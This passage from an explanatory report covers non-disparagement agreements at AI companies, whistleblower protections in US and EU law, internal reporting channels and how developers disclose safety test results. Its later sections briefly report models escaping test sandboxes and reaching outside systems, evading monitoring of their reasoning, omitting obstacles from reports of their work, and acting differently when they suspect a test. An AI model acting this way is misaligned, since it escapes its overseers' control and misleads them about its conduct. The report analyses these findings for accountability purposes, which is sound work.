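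Secrecy about a non-disparagement agreement can mislead people outside the company. When a researcher leaves and says nothing, they may assume that she has no complaints. They would read her silence differently if they knew that she had promised not to criticise the company. The *Canaries* post tried to get round this by asking, in effect, who was free to speak, since only people who are not bound can say so.

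### The complaint to the SEC

The dispute continued after OpenAI's May concessions. In June 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC, and on 1 July their lawyers sent a seven-page letter to the agency's chairman, Gary Gensler. The Washington Post obtained the letter from Grassley's office and made it public in *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*.

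The complaint rests on SEC Rule 21F-17(a). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026), the rule prohibits any person from taking any action to impede someone from communicating directly with the SEC's staff about a possible securities violation. A company can break the rule by having people sign a restrictive contract, even if it never sues anyone. Because the rule covers "any person", it applies to private companies such as OpenAI as well as listed ones.

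The whistleblowers' lawyers objected to four features of OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements:

- The non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they could give confidential information to federal authorities. Anyone who followed this rule would have warned OpenAI about the report and given it a chance to refuse.
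- Employees had to keep the agreements confidential, which made it harder for regulators to discover the other terms.
- Employees had to give up any right to a whistleblower award. The SEC can pay people whose reports lead to a successful enforcement action, and such a payment could matter a great deal to someone who fears losing her equity.

An OpenAI spokeswoman replied that the company wanted to protect its employees' rights and had already made important changes to its departure process, according to heise's *OpenAI*. The lawyers had anticipated this defence by citing KBR, an engineering company that the SEC penalised in 2015, in its first case about such agreements, even though KBR had agreed to fix the wording and contact the people who had signed. On that precedent, OpenAI's corrections in May could not by themselves excuse its earlier contracts. The lawyers also cited J.P. Morgan,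 which paid $18 million in January 2024 over confidentiality terms it had imposed on clients.

No outcome of the complaint is publicly known. The whistleblowers' lawyer Stephen Kohn told The Washington Post in July 2024 that the SEC had responded, but the newspaper could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. The SEC was still enforcing the rule on 22 May 2026, when it fined the retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that discouraged senior staff from whistleblowing, Morrison Foerster reports.

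Even a victory would have been of limited use to employees worried about AI safety. The rule protects reports to the SEC about securities violations, such as misleading investors. An engineer who believes that her company rushed its testing for bioweapons risks may have no securities violation to report, and the rule gives her no right to tell a journalist, an AI researcher or the public.

### The companies' case for confidentiality

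AI developers have good reasons to keep some information secret. A former employee who published a model's weights, or a reliable way to bypass its safeguards, could cause serious harm. Details of a safety test can also be dangerous if they show which steps in making a weapon the model performed well. These risks are arguments for a non-disclosure agreement but not for a non-disparagement clause, which adds no protection for secrets.

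Employers defend non-disparagement clauses mainly on grounds of fairness. A dismissed employee may give a one-sided account in public, and the employer often can't answer without revealing private information about other staff or risking a lawsuit. Startup founders who joined the online debate said such clauses were common in severance agreements. One company's representative believed the clauses had prevented unfair criticism in a few cases.

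A non-disparagement clause prevents fair criticism as well as unfair criticism. Unfair criticism is a real problem for employers, but defamation law already gives them some remedy against damaging falsehoods. The public loses more from the silencing of fair criticism at a frontier developer than at an ordinary startup, because the developer's staff may be the only people able to contradict its safety reports.

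The founders also argued that severance is a voluntary exchange. A dismissed employee receives a few extra weeks' or months' pay in return for her silence, and she can turn the money down if she would rather speak. OpenAI's terms were different, because Kokotajlo risked most of what his family owned, not just a bonus, when he refused to sign.

Companies also keep severance agreements secret so that other employees do not demand the same payments. For that, they only need to hide the amount, not the fact that someone signed a non-disparagement clause.

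### Anthropic and other developers

In the summer of 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in an online discussion that his company had used non-disparagement agreements too, by default in severance agreements and also in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had never tied them to vested equity and had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June because their routine use conflicted with its mission. He added that anyone who had signed one was now free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clauses against people who raised safety concerns.

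Former staff disputed part of this account. McCandlish had expressed regret that some agreements were "unclear" about whether people could disclose them, but one former employee replied that his had explicitly forbidden him to discuss its existence or terms. Anthropic said it was not claiming that it had never offered a confidential agreement. It released that employee from the whole clause and said it would still honour its own obligations to former staff, such as those in mutual agreements.

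Critics also asked why Anthropic had not disclosed its terms in May, when OpenAI's became news. Anthropic said it was already changing its contracts in June, but it explained them publicly only after outsiders raised the matter. Its terms had been much milder than OpenAI's, because employees who refused to sign lost severance pay but kept equity they had already earned. But since both companies had kept their terms secret, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was content or bound by a contract.

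Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, commits the company not to impose non-disparagement terms in a way that could "impede or discourage" people "from publicly raising safety concerns". Any such clause must leave people free to raise safety concerns and to reveal that the clause exists. The commitment goes further than OpenAI's 2024 statement because it also covers job candidates and makes no exception for mutual agreements, but it is narrower in subject. Anthropic could still use a clause to stop criticism of its finances or its treatment of staff, and people may disagree about what counts as a safety concern.

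The company can also change the promise by changing the policy. Anthropic (2026) comprehensively rewrote the framework in February 2026 and had issued three more versions by the end of May. A former employee who wants to rely on the 2025 wording therefore has to check whether it is still in force, whereas a clause in her contract would not change without her agreement.

Meta and Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, are publicly traded, so their staff, unlike OpenAI's, can sell vested shares without waiting for an invitation to a tender offer. That removes one means of pressure, but it isn't evidence about the wording of their severance agreements. One former OpenAI employee wrote under the *Canaries* post that Alphabet had imposed a "more normal and time-bounded" non-solicitation clause, which generally bars recruiting former colleagues or taking customers. A single person's contract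 is weak evidence about a company's standard terms. Elon Musk's xAI was still private when the OpenAI story broke, so it could in principle have used tender offers in the same way, though this isn't evidence that it did. It is not safe to assume that the terms at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are less restrictive than those at OpenAI and Anthropic, which both explained theirs under outside pressure.

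### Leaving with and without equity in 2026

Two researchers who left in 2026 publicly criticised the industry, and neither said a contract had stopped him. Their cases show how equity can affect a person's choices even when the company makes no threat.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had worked there for four months, and staff had to stay for six before any equity vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Unlike Kokotajlo, he did not risk losing equity he had already earned, so his case does not test Anthropic's assurance about vested equity. An employee with the same worries but less resolve might have waited two more months. Coxon said he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", although he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

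*‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July after eight months and wrote online the next morning that the leading AI companies were overvalued. He advised former colleagues to sell their shares in tender offers if they could. Ho held about $700,000 in OpenAI shares that he could not sell until the company had gone public and a further waiting period, called a lock-up, had ended. A lock-up delays sales whatever a shareholder says, so OpenAI was not punishing him. But the shares made up a "huge proportion" of his net worth, and he would lose money if investors believed his criticism.

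## Legal protection for employees who report safety concerns

An employee can lose her job for speaking out even if her contract allows her to speak. Most employment in the United States is "at will", so an employer can dismiss someone for almost any reason unless a statute or contract forbids it. Whistleblower laws create exceptions, but most protect only people who report that someone has broken the law. Much of what worries staff at AI companies is legal, so most of these laws would not protect them for reporting it.

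### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while no regulation yet covered many of the dangers that worried them. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name.

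They argued that the companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak duties to tell governments, and none to tell the public. That leaves employees among the few people who can hold the companies to account, and confidentiality agreements prevent them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves. The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

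1. The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity or other earned benefits.
2. It will provide a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former staff to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. It will let staff raise such concerns openly, including with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
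4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept, because accepting it means tolerating leaks. The signatories tried to limit it by agreeing that staff should not reveal confidential information unnecessarily, and should first try an adequate anonymous process once one existed. But they didn't say who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed, and a company and a worried employee could easily disagree about both.

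American law currently offers these employees little protection. The opinion article *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that no single federal statute covers all whistleblowers. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only if they work for the government. Federal protections for private employees mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities violations under the SEC's rule. Most state laws protect only reports of illegality, though New York is an exception.

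One reason to protect only reports of illegal conduct is that a court can usually decide whether a company broke a rule, but is poorly placed to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release, a question on which experts disagree. Employers also fear that anyone they dismiss could claim to have been fired over a disagreement about safety. Lawmakers who want to protect warnings about legal conduct therefore need another test to separate serious warnings from ordinary workplace disputes.

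### One engineer under three laws

Suppose a product engineer at a frontier developer, who is not on its safety team, learns that the company released a model without testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The company had run this test on earlier models, but no law required it. She reports the missing test to a government agency, and the company fires her a month later.

The table compares her position under California's SB 53, the European Union's Whistleblower Directive as it applies to the AI Act (the EU's main law on artificial intelligence), and the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

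| | SB 53 | EU directive and AI Act | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Protects reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026 | Still pending in November 2026 |
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Anyone who learned of the breach through work, including contractors, former staff and job applicants | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
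| What the person must reasonably believe | That there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI rules | That the information is true and concerns a breach of the AI Act | That there is a security vulnerability, a breach of federal law or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
| Whom the person may tell | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate | The company, public authorities and, in some cases, the public | Congress, the Justice Department or a boss |
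| Remedy for retaliation | A lawsuit, with an injunction and lawyers' fees available | Compensation and interim relief under national law | Reinstatement and double back pay |
| The engineer's position | Not protected for a warning about danger alone | Protected if she had good grounds to think the AI Act required the test | Protected if she can tie the missing test to a specific danger |

### California

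Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Its whistleblower provisions protect some reports of danger even when nobody has broken a law, so they partly close the gap that the open letter described. But they protect only a "covered employee", someone whose job includes dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a death caused by a model that has escaped its developer's control. The engineer isn't covered, however good her evidence is, because she builds products.

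A member of the safety team who made the same report would still have to show reasonable cause to believe that a "catastrophic risk" posed a danger. California defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also take one of a few listed forms, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

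Sayidali and colleagues consider that threshold too high, and one of their examples supports them. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had foreseen this serious failure might still have had trouble showing that she reasonably expected 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

Skipping the test also means there are no results to show that the model is dangerous. Even the colleague on the safety team would need other grounds for concern, perhaps an earlier model that had come close to giving useful help with a weapon. The less the company has tested, the harder it is for its staff to describe the danger in the terms the law requires.

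The engineer may also be protected by California's general whistleblower law, which covers employees in any job, but only if they have reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken a law or regulation. SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the company promised the biological test in its framework, skipping it would probably be a violation, and the engineer could report it under the general law. If the company promised only "appropriate" testing, she would have a much weaker case. A company that writes a vague framework therefore gives its staff less protection and the public less information.

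Soon after the law passed, critics attacked its limits on who is covered. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. Earlier drafts had covered employees generally, as well as some contractors and unpaid advisers. Newsom's office, however, promoted the final law as protecting whistleblowers who disclose significant health and safety risks from frontier models.

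Staff outside the safety team may be the first to notice that the team has not done its work, because they see the launch schedule. They also have less reason to defend the team's decisions. One defence of the narrower version is that the safety team is likely to have the best evidence and that everyone else can still report illegality under the general law, but this does not help in the engineer's case.

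Employees who do qualify get fairly strong protection. A developer may not enforce a contract that prevents these employees from making a protected report, and the largest developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. From 2027, the state attorney general must publish an annual summary of covered employees' reports, with names removed. The summary will provide figures similar to those Warren and Trahan requested from OpenAI in 2024, which concerned reports to the company's hotline.

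### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Article 87 of the AI Act extended the directive to breaches of that act from 2 August 2026. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. For about eight months before the extension took effect, people could report breaches of the AI Act to the office but could not be sure that the directive protected them.

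The directive protects employees who learn of a breach through their work, regardless of job title. It also covers contractors, trainees, shareholders, former employees and colleagues who help with a report.

Unlike SB 53, the directive has no separate category for dangers that break no law, so an engineer's report must concern a breach. But the AI Act imposes more duties than American law does. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess systemic risks and document adversarial testing. An engineer who knows that the company released a model in Europe without its usual weapons test therefore has decent grounds to suspect a breach. If the Commission later concludes that the other tests were enough, she keeps her protection as long as her belief was reasonable when she reported.

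The directive's definition of a breach also includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules, even if it does not look unlawful. This might include running the required evaluation with too few questions to find anything.

Under the directive, an employee can go straight to a public authority without telling the company first. The authority should normally acknowledge her report within seven days and tell her within three months what it has done. She may go public if nobody takes appropriate action in time, or immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. This right to go public comes closest to the open letter's fourth demand, and neither SB 53 nor the federal bill expressly offers anything similar.

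The directive's main limitation is geographical. It works through national laws, so an engineer employed in Dublin can sue under Irish law, but a colleague in San Francisco probably couldn't get their job back through a European court. Most leading developers have their headquarters and much of their research staff in the United States.

The Commission's July 2025 code of practice goes a little further. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate against people who tell authorities about systemic risks from their models. The promise covers staff who report a risk even if they cannot identify a breach. But signing is voluntary, and the code does not give a dismissed employee a right to sue.

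### The federal bill

Senator Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Congress in May 2025. It protects reports about what it calls an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation".

The first is a security failure that could let someone acquire advanced AI technology by theft or other means. This covers an employee who finds that model weights are badly protected, even if no one has stolen them. It does not help the engineer, because skipping a test does not make a model easier to steal.

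Under the bill, an AI violation can be a breach of federal law connected with AI or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. Sayidali and colleagues regard the second part as the bill's defining feature because it covers dangers that no law yet addresses. The bill sets no minimum number of casualties, so the employee who foresaw the Hugging Face incident would have a better case under it than under SB 53.

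The engineer would also meet the first requirement of the bill before the U.S. Congress, which defines a covered individual to include current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. The 2025 bill already named contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues say a later version of the proposal added them.

The engineer would have difficulty showing that the danger is "specific". Courts have long interpreted the phrase "substantial and specific danger" in cases about government employees. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior*, a police chief had told a newspaper that staff shortages were endangering the public. The appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. The potential harm from a biological weapon is as serious as any, but the engineer can't estimate its likelihood if nobody has tested the model.

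Her case would be stronger if she could show that the company ignored a known danger. Suppose the previous model had given testers useful advice on a step in making a pathogen, and the company had said it would check whether the new model was more dangerous. Releasing the new model untested would look like a failure to respond. If no earlier model had shown this ability, the company could argue that it had no specific danger to respond to.

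The bill would let an employee take a safety concern to Congress, the Justice Department or her boss, according to Legisletter's summary, *S. 1792*. If the company fired her for doing so, she could win reinstatement and double back pay. An engineer on $300,000 a year who won after two years out of work would get $1.2 million. For comparison, Kokotajlo put about $2 million in vested equity at risk when he refused OpenAI's departure agreement. Much of an AI researcher's pay comes as equity, so the value of the remedy would depend heavily on how a court treated shares that had not vested when she was dismissed.

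Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) notes that the bill, unlike the SEC's award programme, offers no reward for reporting. The federal False Claims Act lets individuals sue on the government's behalf and share in any money recovered, but it deals with fraud against the government. It would not reward someone for reporting a skipped test unless the company had also deceived the government to get money.

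Sayidali and colleagues compare the bill with financial whistleblower laws that Congress passed only after disasters, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the energy company Enron collapsed and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. They argue that Congress already knows enough about how AI companies silence staff to act before a disaster. Legislating for AI is harder, though, because someone who warns about an AI model may be predicting something that has not happened yet, whereas someone who reported accounting fraud at Enron could describe what the company had already done wrong.

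### The attempt to pass the bill in September 2026

The bill went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee on the day Senator Grassley introduced it. According to Grassley's office, it gained six cosponsors, and 22 whistleblower and AI groups wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support it. As of early June 2026, Legisletter still listed the referral to the committee as the bill's latest action.

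Grassley then tried to bypass the committee. In June he and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence policy bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September he tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, Legal 500 reports.

Unanimous consent lets the Senate approve a bill quickly, without a recorded vote, if nobody objects. The attempt failed, since the bill was still pending on 5 November. It is unclear who objected. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Grassley's may have been one of them, in which case members of his own party blocked it.

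A single senator can cause a failure of this kind, so it is weak evidence that a bill lacks support. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) reports that several other bills, including the Kids Online Safety Act, failed the same way in the Senate's last week before the election campaign. The bills that passed unanimously included one to transfer property and water rights around a reservoir to a Colorado city.

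The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before January 2027, and Grassley, who will then be in the minority, would have to reintroduce it. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, is expected to chair the committee holding the bill. Sanders said that Congress was "way, way, way behind" in protecting people from AI, but that does not commit him to this bill.

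### Reporting inside the company

Most employees with a safety concern will tell someone at work before they consider contacting a regulator. This is often sensible, since the company can run a missing test faster than any agency can order one. But the risk of retaliation begins with that internal report, because the people who receive it may work for the person who skipped the test.

Outsiders can compare these channels only by what companies disclose about them. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that of the seven developers it assessed, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy.

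OpenAI has described an anonymous hotline that takes concerns of many kinds. Anthropic's safety framework of May 2025 created a more specialised route, which let staff anonymously tell the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the framework, that the company might not be following it. Reports about that officer could go to the board.

The engineer could use either channel. At Anthropic, her report would go to someone who knew which tests the framework required, but the process was designed for breaches of the framework, so it would fit her case less well if the test was never part of it. OpenAI's hotline accepts a wider range of complaints, but a compliance or legal team may need help to judge whether a missing biology test matters.

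California law now requires the largest developers to give monthly updates on the investigation to covered employees who report concerns anonymously. The companies must also share reports with their officers and directors at least every quarter, but a report does not go to an officer or director accused in it of wrongdoing. Before this law, a manager could drop a complaint without the board learning of it.

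None of these channels meets the open letter's second demand. They lead to people inside the company, while the signatories also wanted reports to go to regulators and an independent expert body. It is also hard to make reporting "verifiably" anonymous. A hotline may conceal a caller's name, but if only six people knew that the company had skipped a test, managers may be able to guess who called.

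A reporting channel is also of little use if executives ignore the warnings they receive. According to a September 2026 New York Times report, which Lau and colleagues summarise, OpenAI staff warned that the company's oversight of its model tests was too weak, and executives dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases. The complaints about GPT-4o two years earlier were similar. If the report is accurate, the staff reached people with authority, so better anonymity would have protected them but would not have made the executives act.

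### Why retaliation is hard to prove

In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to the launch of an "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raising concerns about child safety. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised and that she had committed sexual discrimination against a male employee, while she denies discriminating against anyone.

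The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't establish why she was dismissed. A company may discover real misconduct by someone who recently complained, or it may look for misconduct because she complained. To tell which happened, an outsider would need to know who accused her and when, what the investigation found, and whether OpenAI had dismissed other executives over similar accusations. OpenAI holds most of that evidence and can legitimately withhold some of it for privacy, but then nobody outside the company can check its account.

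SB 53 had just come into force when she was fired, but it would probably not have covered her warning, because the harm she feared, though serious, was not among the catastrophic risks the law lists. Under the federal bill, she could have argued that OpenAI had failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger to children. She would still have had to show that OpenAI fired her for raising that danger.

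Because employers control the evidence, some lawmakers have shifted part of the burden of proof to them. In California, a covered employee must show that her report was probably a contributing factor in her dismissal, even if it was not the main one. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. Under the EU directive, she need only show that she made a protected report and then suffered harm. The court then presumes that the employer retaliated, and the employer must prove that it had another justification.

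Sarbanes-Oxley uses a test similar to California's. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a whistleblower suing under that act need not prove that the employer meant to retaliate. This helps whistleblowers a lot, because managers rarely put that motive in writing.

Even with these rules, retaliation can be hard to prove. An employee generally has to show that the people who fired her knew about her report. Reporting anonymously makes retaliation less likely, but it also lets them plausibly say that they did not know. A company can also punish someone without dismissing her, for instance by moving her to a dull project, cutting her bonus or leaving her out of a tender offer. It may have ordinary business reasons for doing any of these things, and she may not know how it treated her colleagues.

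Many American employment contracts also require employees to take disputes to private arbitration instead of court. If an arbitrator finds that a company retaliated, the public may never hear of it, and the next employee cannot use the finding to show a pattern. The federal bill would bar companies from enforcing arbitration clauses against AI whistleblowers who signed them before the dispute arose.

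## What developers publish about their safety tests

An employee may notice that her company skipped a safety test, but outsiders have to rely on the documents the company publishes, chiefly its safety framework and system cards. Some laws now require these documents, but the developer still chooses the tests, runs most of them and writes up the results.

### From the laboratory to the system card

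A developer's framework determines which dangers the developer looks for. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three kinds of dangerous capability that the company tracks: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The company tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. A model reaches the "High" level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the company's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

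The framework gives less weight to dangers outside these categories. OpenAI put sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, in a separate group for further research because it did not yet meet all the criteria. The company removed persuasion from the framework and deals with it through other rules, such as limits on using its products for political campaigning. OpenAI could therefore follow its framework without testing how well a new model persuades voters.

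A typical test goes through four steps before the public hears of it:

1. Testers give the model questions or tasks and record what it does.
2. People or other AI models grade those records and turn them into scores.
3. The company compares the scores with its thresholds and decides what safeguards the model needs.
4. The company writes the system card, leaving out details that might help an attacker or a competitor.

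Developers publish their release decisions and some of their test scores. They keep private most of the records of what the model did during testing, which a sceptic would most want to read.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company makes these decisions. A new model starts in sandboxes, which are computing environments that restrict what it can reach. OpenAI's staff then use it for practical work, and customers get it last. The model has to pass a safety review before each move. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Everyone involved in these reviews and decisions belongs to OpenAI or to the foundation that controls it.

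Even so, system cards contain bad news. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026, it reported that one of the two versions, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. Both versions were also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praised the company for admitting that Astra had reached the High level for self-improvement "rather than dodging".

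Developers can also change a card after release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a change log, as did the card for GPT-6 Astra. In the earlier log, OpenAI (2026) records that on 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had misconfigured the original evaluation. Anyone who quoted those scores in the first weeks after release quoted wrong figures, but could learn of the correction from the log.

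Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which are not tied to the release of one model. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, breaks the company's case on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) into eight numbered claims. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Another is that its models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects everything they do. This layout lets critics challenge a particular claim and see which conclusions depend on it.

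The confidence levels are harder to use. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The company attached no numbers to these ratings, so readers cannot tell whether the estimated risk doubled or grew tenfold.

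### What an outsider can check in one card

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, together with Fable 5.2, a version of the same model with stricter safeguards. Fable is broadly available, while organisations generally have to apply for access to Mythos. The table lists some of Anthropic's main findings, as summarised in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and shows how far someone outside the company could check them.

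| What Anthropic reported | What an outsider can check | What an outsider cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, against 81.3 percent for Opus 5.5 | The vulnerabilities are public, so an approved user could build a similar test | The figure for Opus 5.5, because Anthropic switched off its safeguards for the test |
| Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files outside its sandbox in 3.1 percent of more than 1,800 scenarios | Whether the rate fell from earlier models, if one trusts Anthropic's figures | Whether the model would behave the same way outside a test |
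| Fable 5.2 blocks about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and its safeguards are as robust | Whether Fable blocks a particular request | The overall figure, which depends on Anthropic's records of customer use |
| UK AISI, Frontier Design and METR tested the model before release | Whether the testers confirm this, and anything they publish | Any findings the testers agreed to keep confidential |
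| The risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations is low | The reasons Anthropic gives | What probability "low" stands for |

(METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be.)

Mythos 5 went outside its sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent, which looks like a large improvement. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping it, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use and are more useful for comparing models.

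But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. A model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes it harder to predict how the models will behave in the real world.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that the card gives readers almost no help in judging how much the model's suspicion of being tested affected its behavior. Anthropic had used tools that read a model's internal activity to examine transcripts from another set of tests. In 43 percent of the transcripts, the tools linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. But cheema found little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how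 much.

The omission could hide a much higher rate of leaving the sandbox when Mythos 5.2 doesn't suspect a test. If the model never leaves when it does suspect one, its rate in the other scenarios depends on how often it was suspicious. If it suspected a test in 43 percent of the sandbox scenarios, its rate in the others was 5.4 percent (3.1 ÷ 0.57), still far below the 39 percent for Mythos 5. If it suspected a test in 90 percent of them, its rate in the others was 31 percent, and most of the improvement disappears. Neither result is an estimate, because the 43 percent comes from different tests. Anthropic could narrow the range by reporting separately on scenarios the model took for tests and those it took for real.

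Anthropic's finding on AI research is also hard to check. The company looks at whether AI has doubled the pace of its own development work. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputes the company's conclusion about the newer model, citing an estimate by METR of about 1.9 times, and finds the thresholds unclear. A small change in method can push an estimate that close past the twofold threshold. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement because it depends on records of how Anthropic's staff work.

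### How much the frameworks promise

Readers can only say that a company broke the promises in its safety framework if those promises are specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) tested how specific they are. The study, written at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, scored twelve companies that had promised frameworks at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul and then published them. Six other companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had promised a framework there but had not published one.

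The researchers scored each company on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: how it identifies risks, how it analyses them, what safeguards it plans, and who makes decisions and checks them. For example, one criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept, such as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0 to 100 percent. A company got 0 if its framework did not mention the matter, 25 for partial treatment with few details, and 100 only for exemplary treatment. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored the fourth, governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency.

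The table gives the results for some of the companies, in percent.

| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Safeguards | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 |
| Meta | 21 | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 |
| xAI | 16 | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 |
| Cohere (lowest) | 8 | 7 | 5 | 12 | 7 |
| Median of all twelve | 18 | 16 | 17 | 21 | 20 |
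| Best score on every criterion, combined | 54 | 47 | 39 | 54 | 75 |

The last row describes an imaginary company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion. It would score three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow from older industries. For instance, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, although banks and manufacturers have had internal auditors for decades.

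No company scored above 10 percent on looking for kinds of danger nobody has yet identified, and all scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Most left open whether they would pause development, using phrases such as "as appropriate".

The scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding. The researchers took them from a proposal based on practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and call them an aspirational benchmark. The proposal's lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on this study. SaferAI had helped G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, which came third with 24 percent. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for every score.

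A more basic limitation is that the study scored documents rather than conduct, so a careful company with a short framework could score lower than a careless one with a long framework. The study notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although the company had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. The choice of evidence also affects the ranking. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind because Meta's framework describes specific threat scenarios, but the website AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Anthropic's score applies to its May 2025 framework, not the 2026 rewrite.

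### What the laws require

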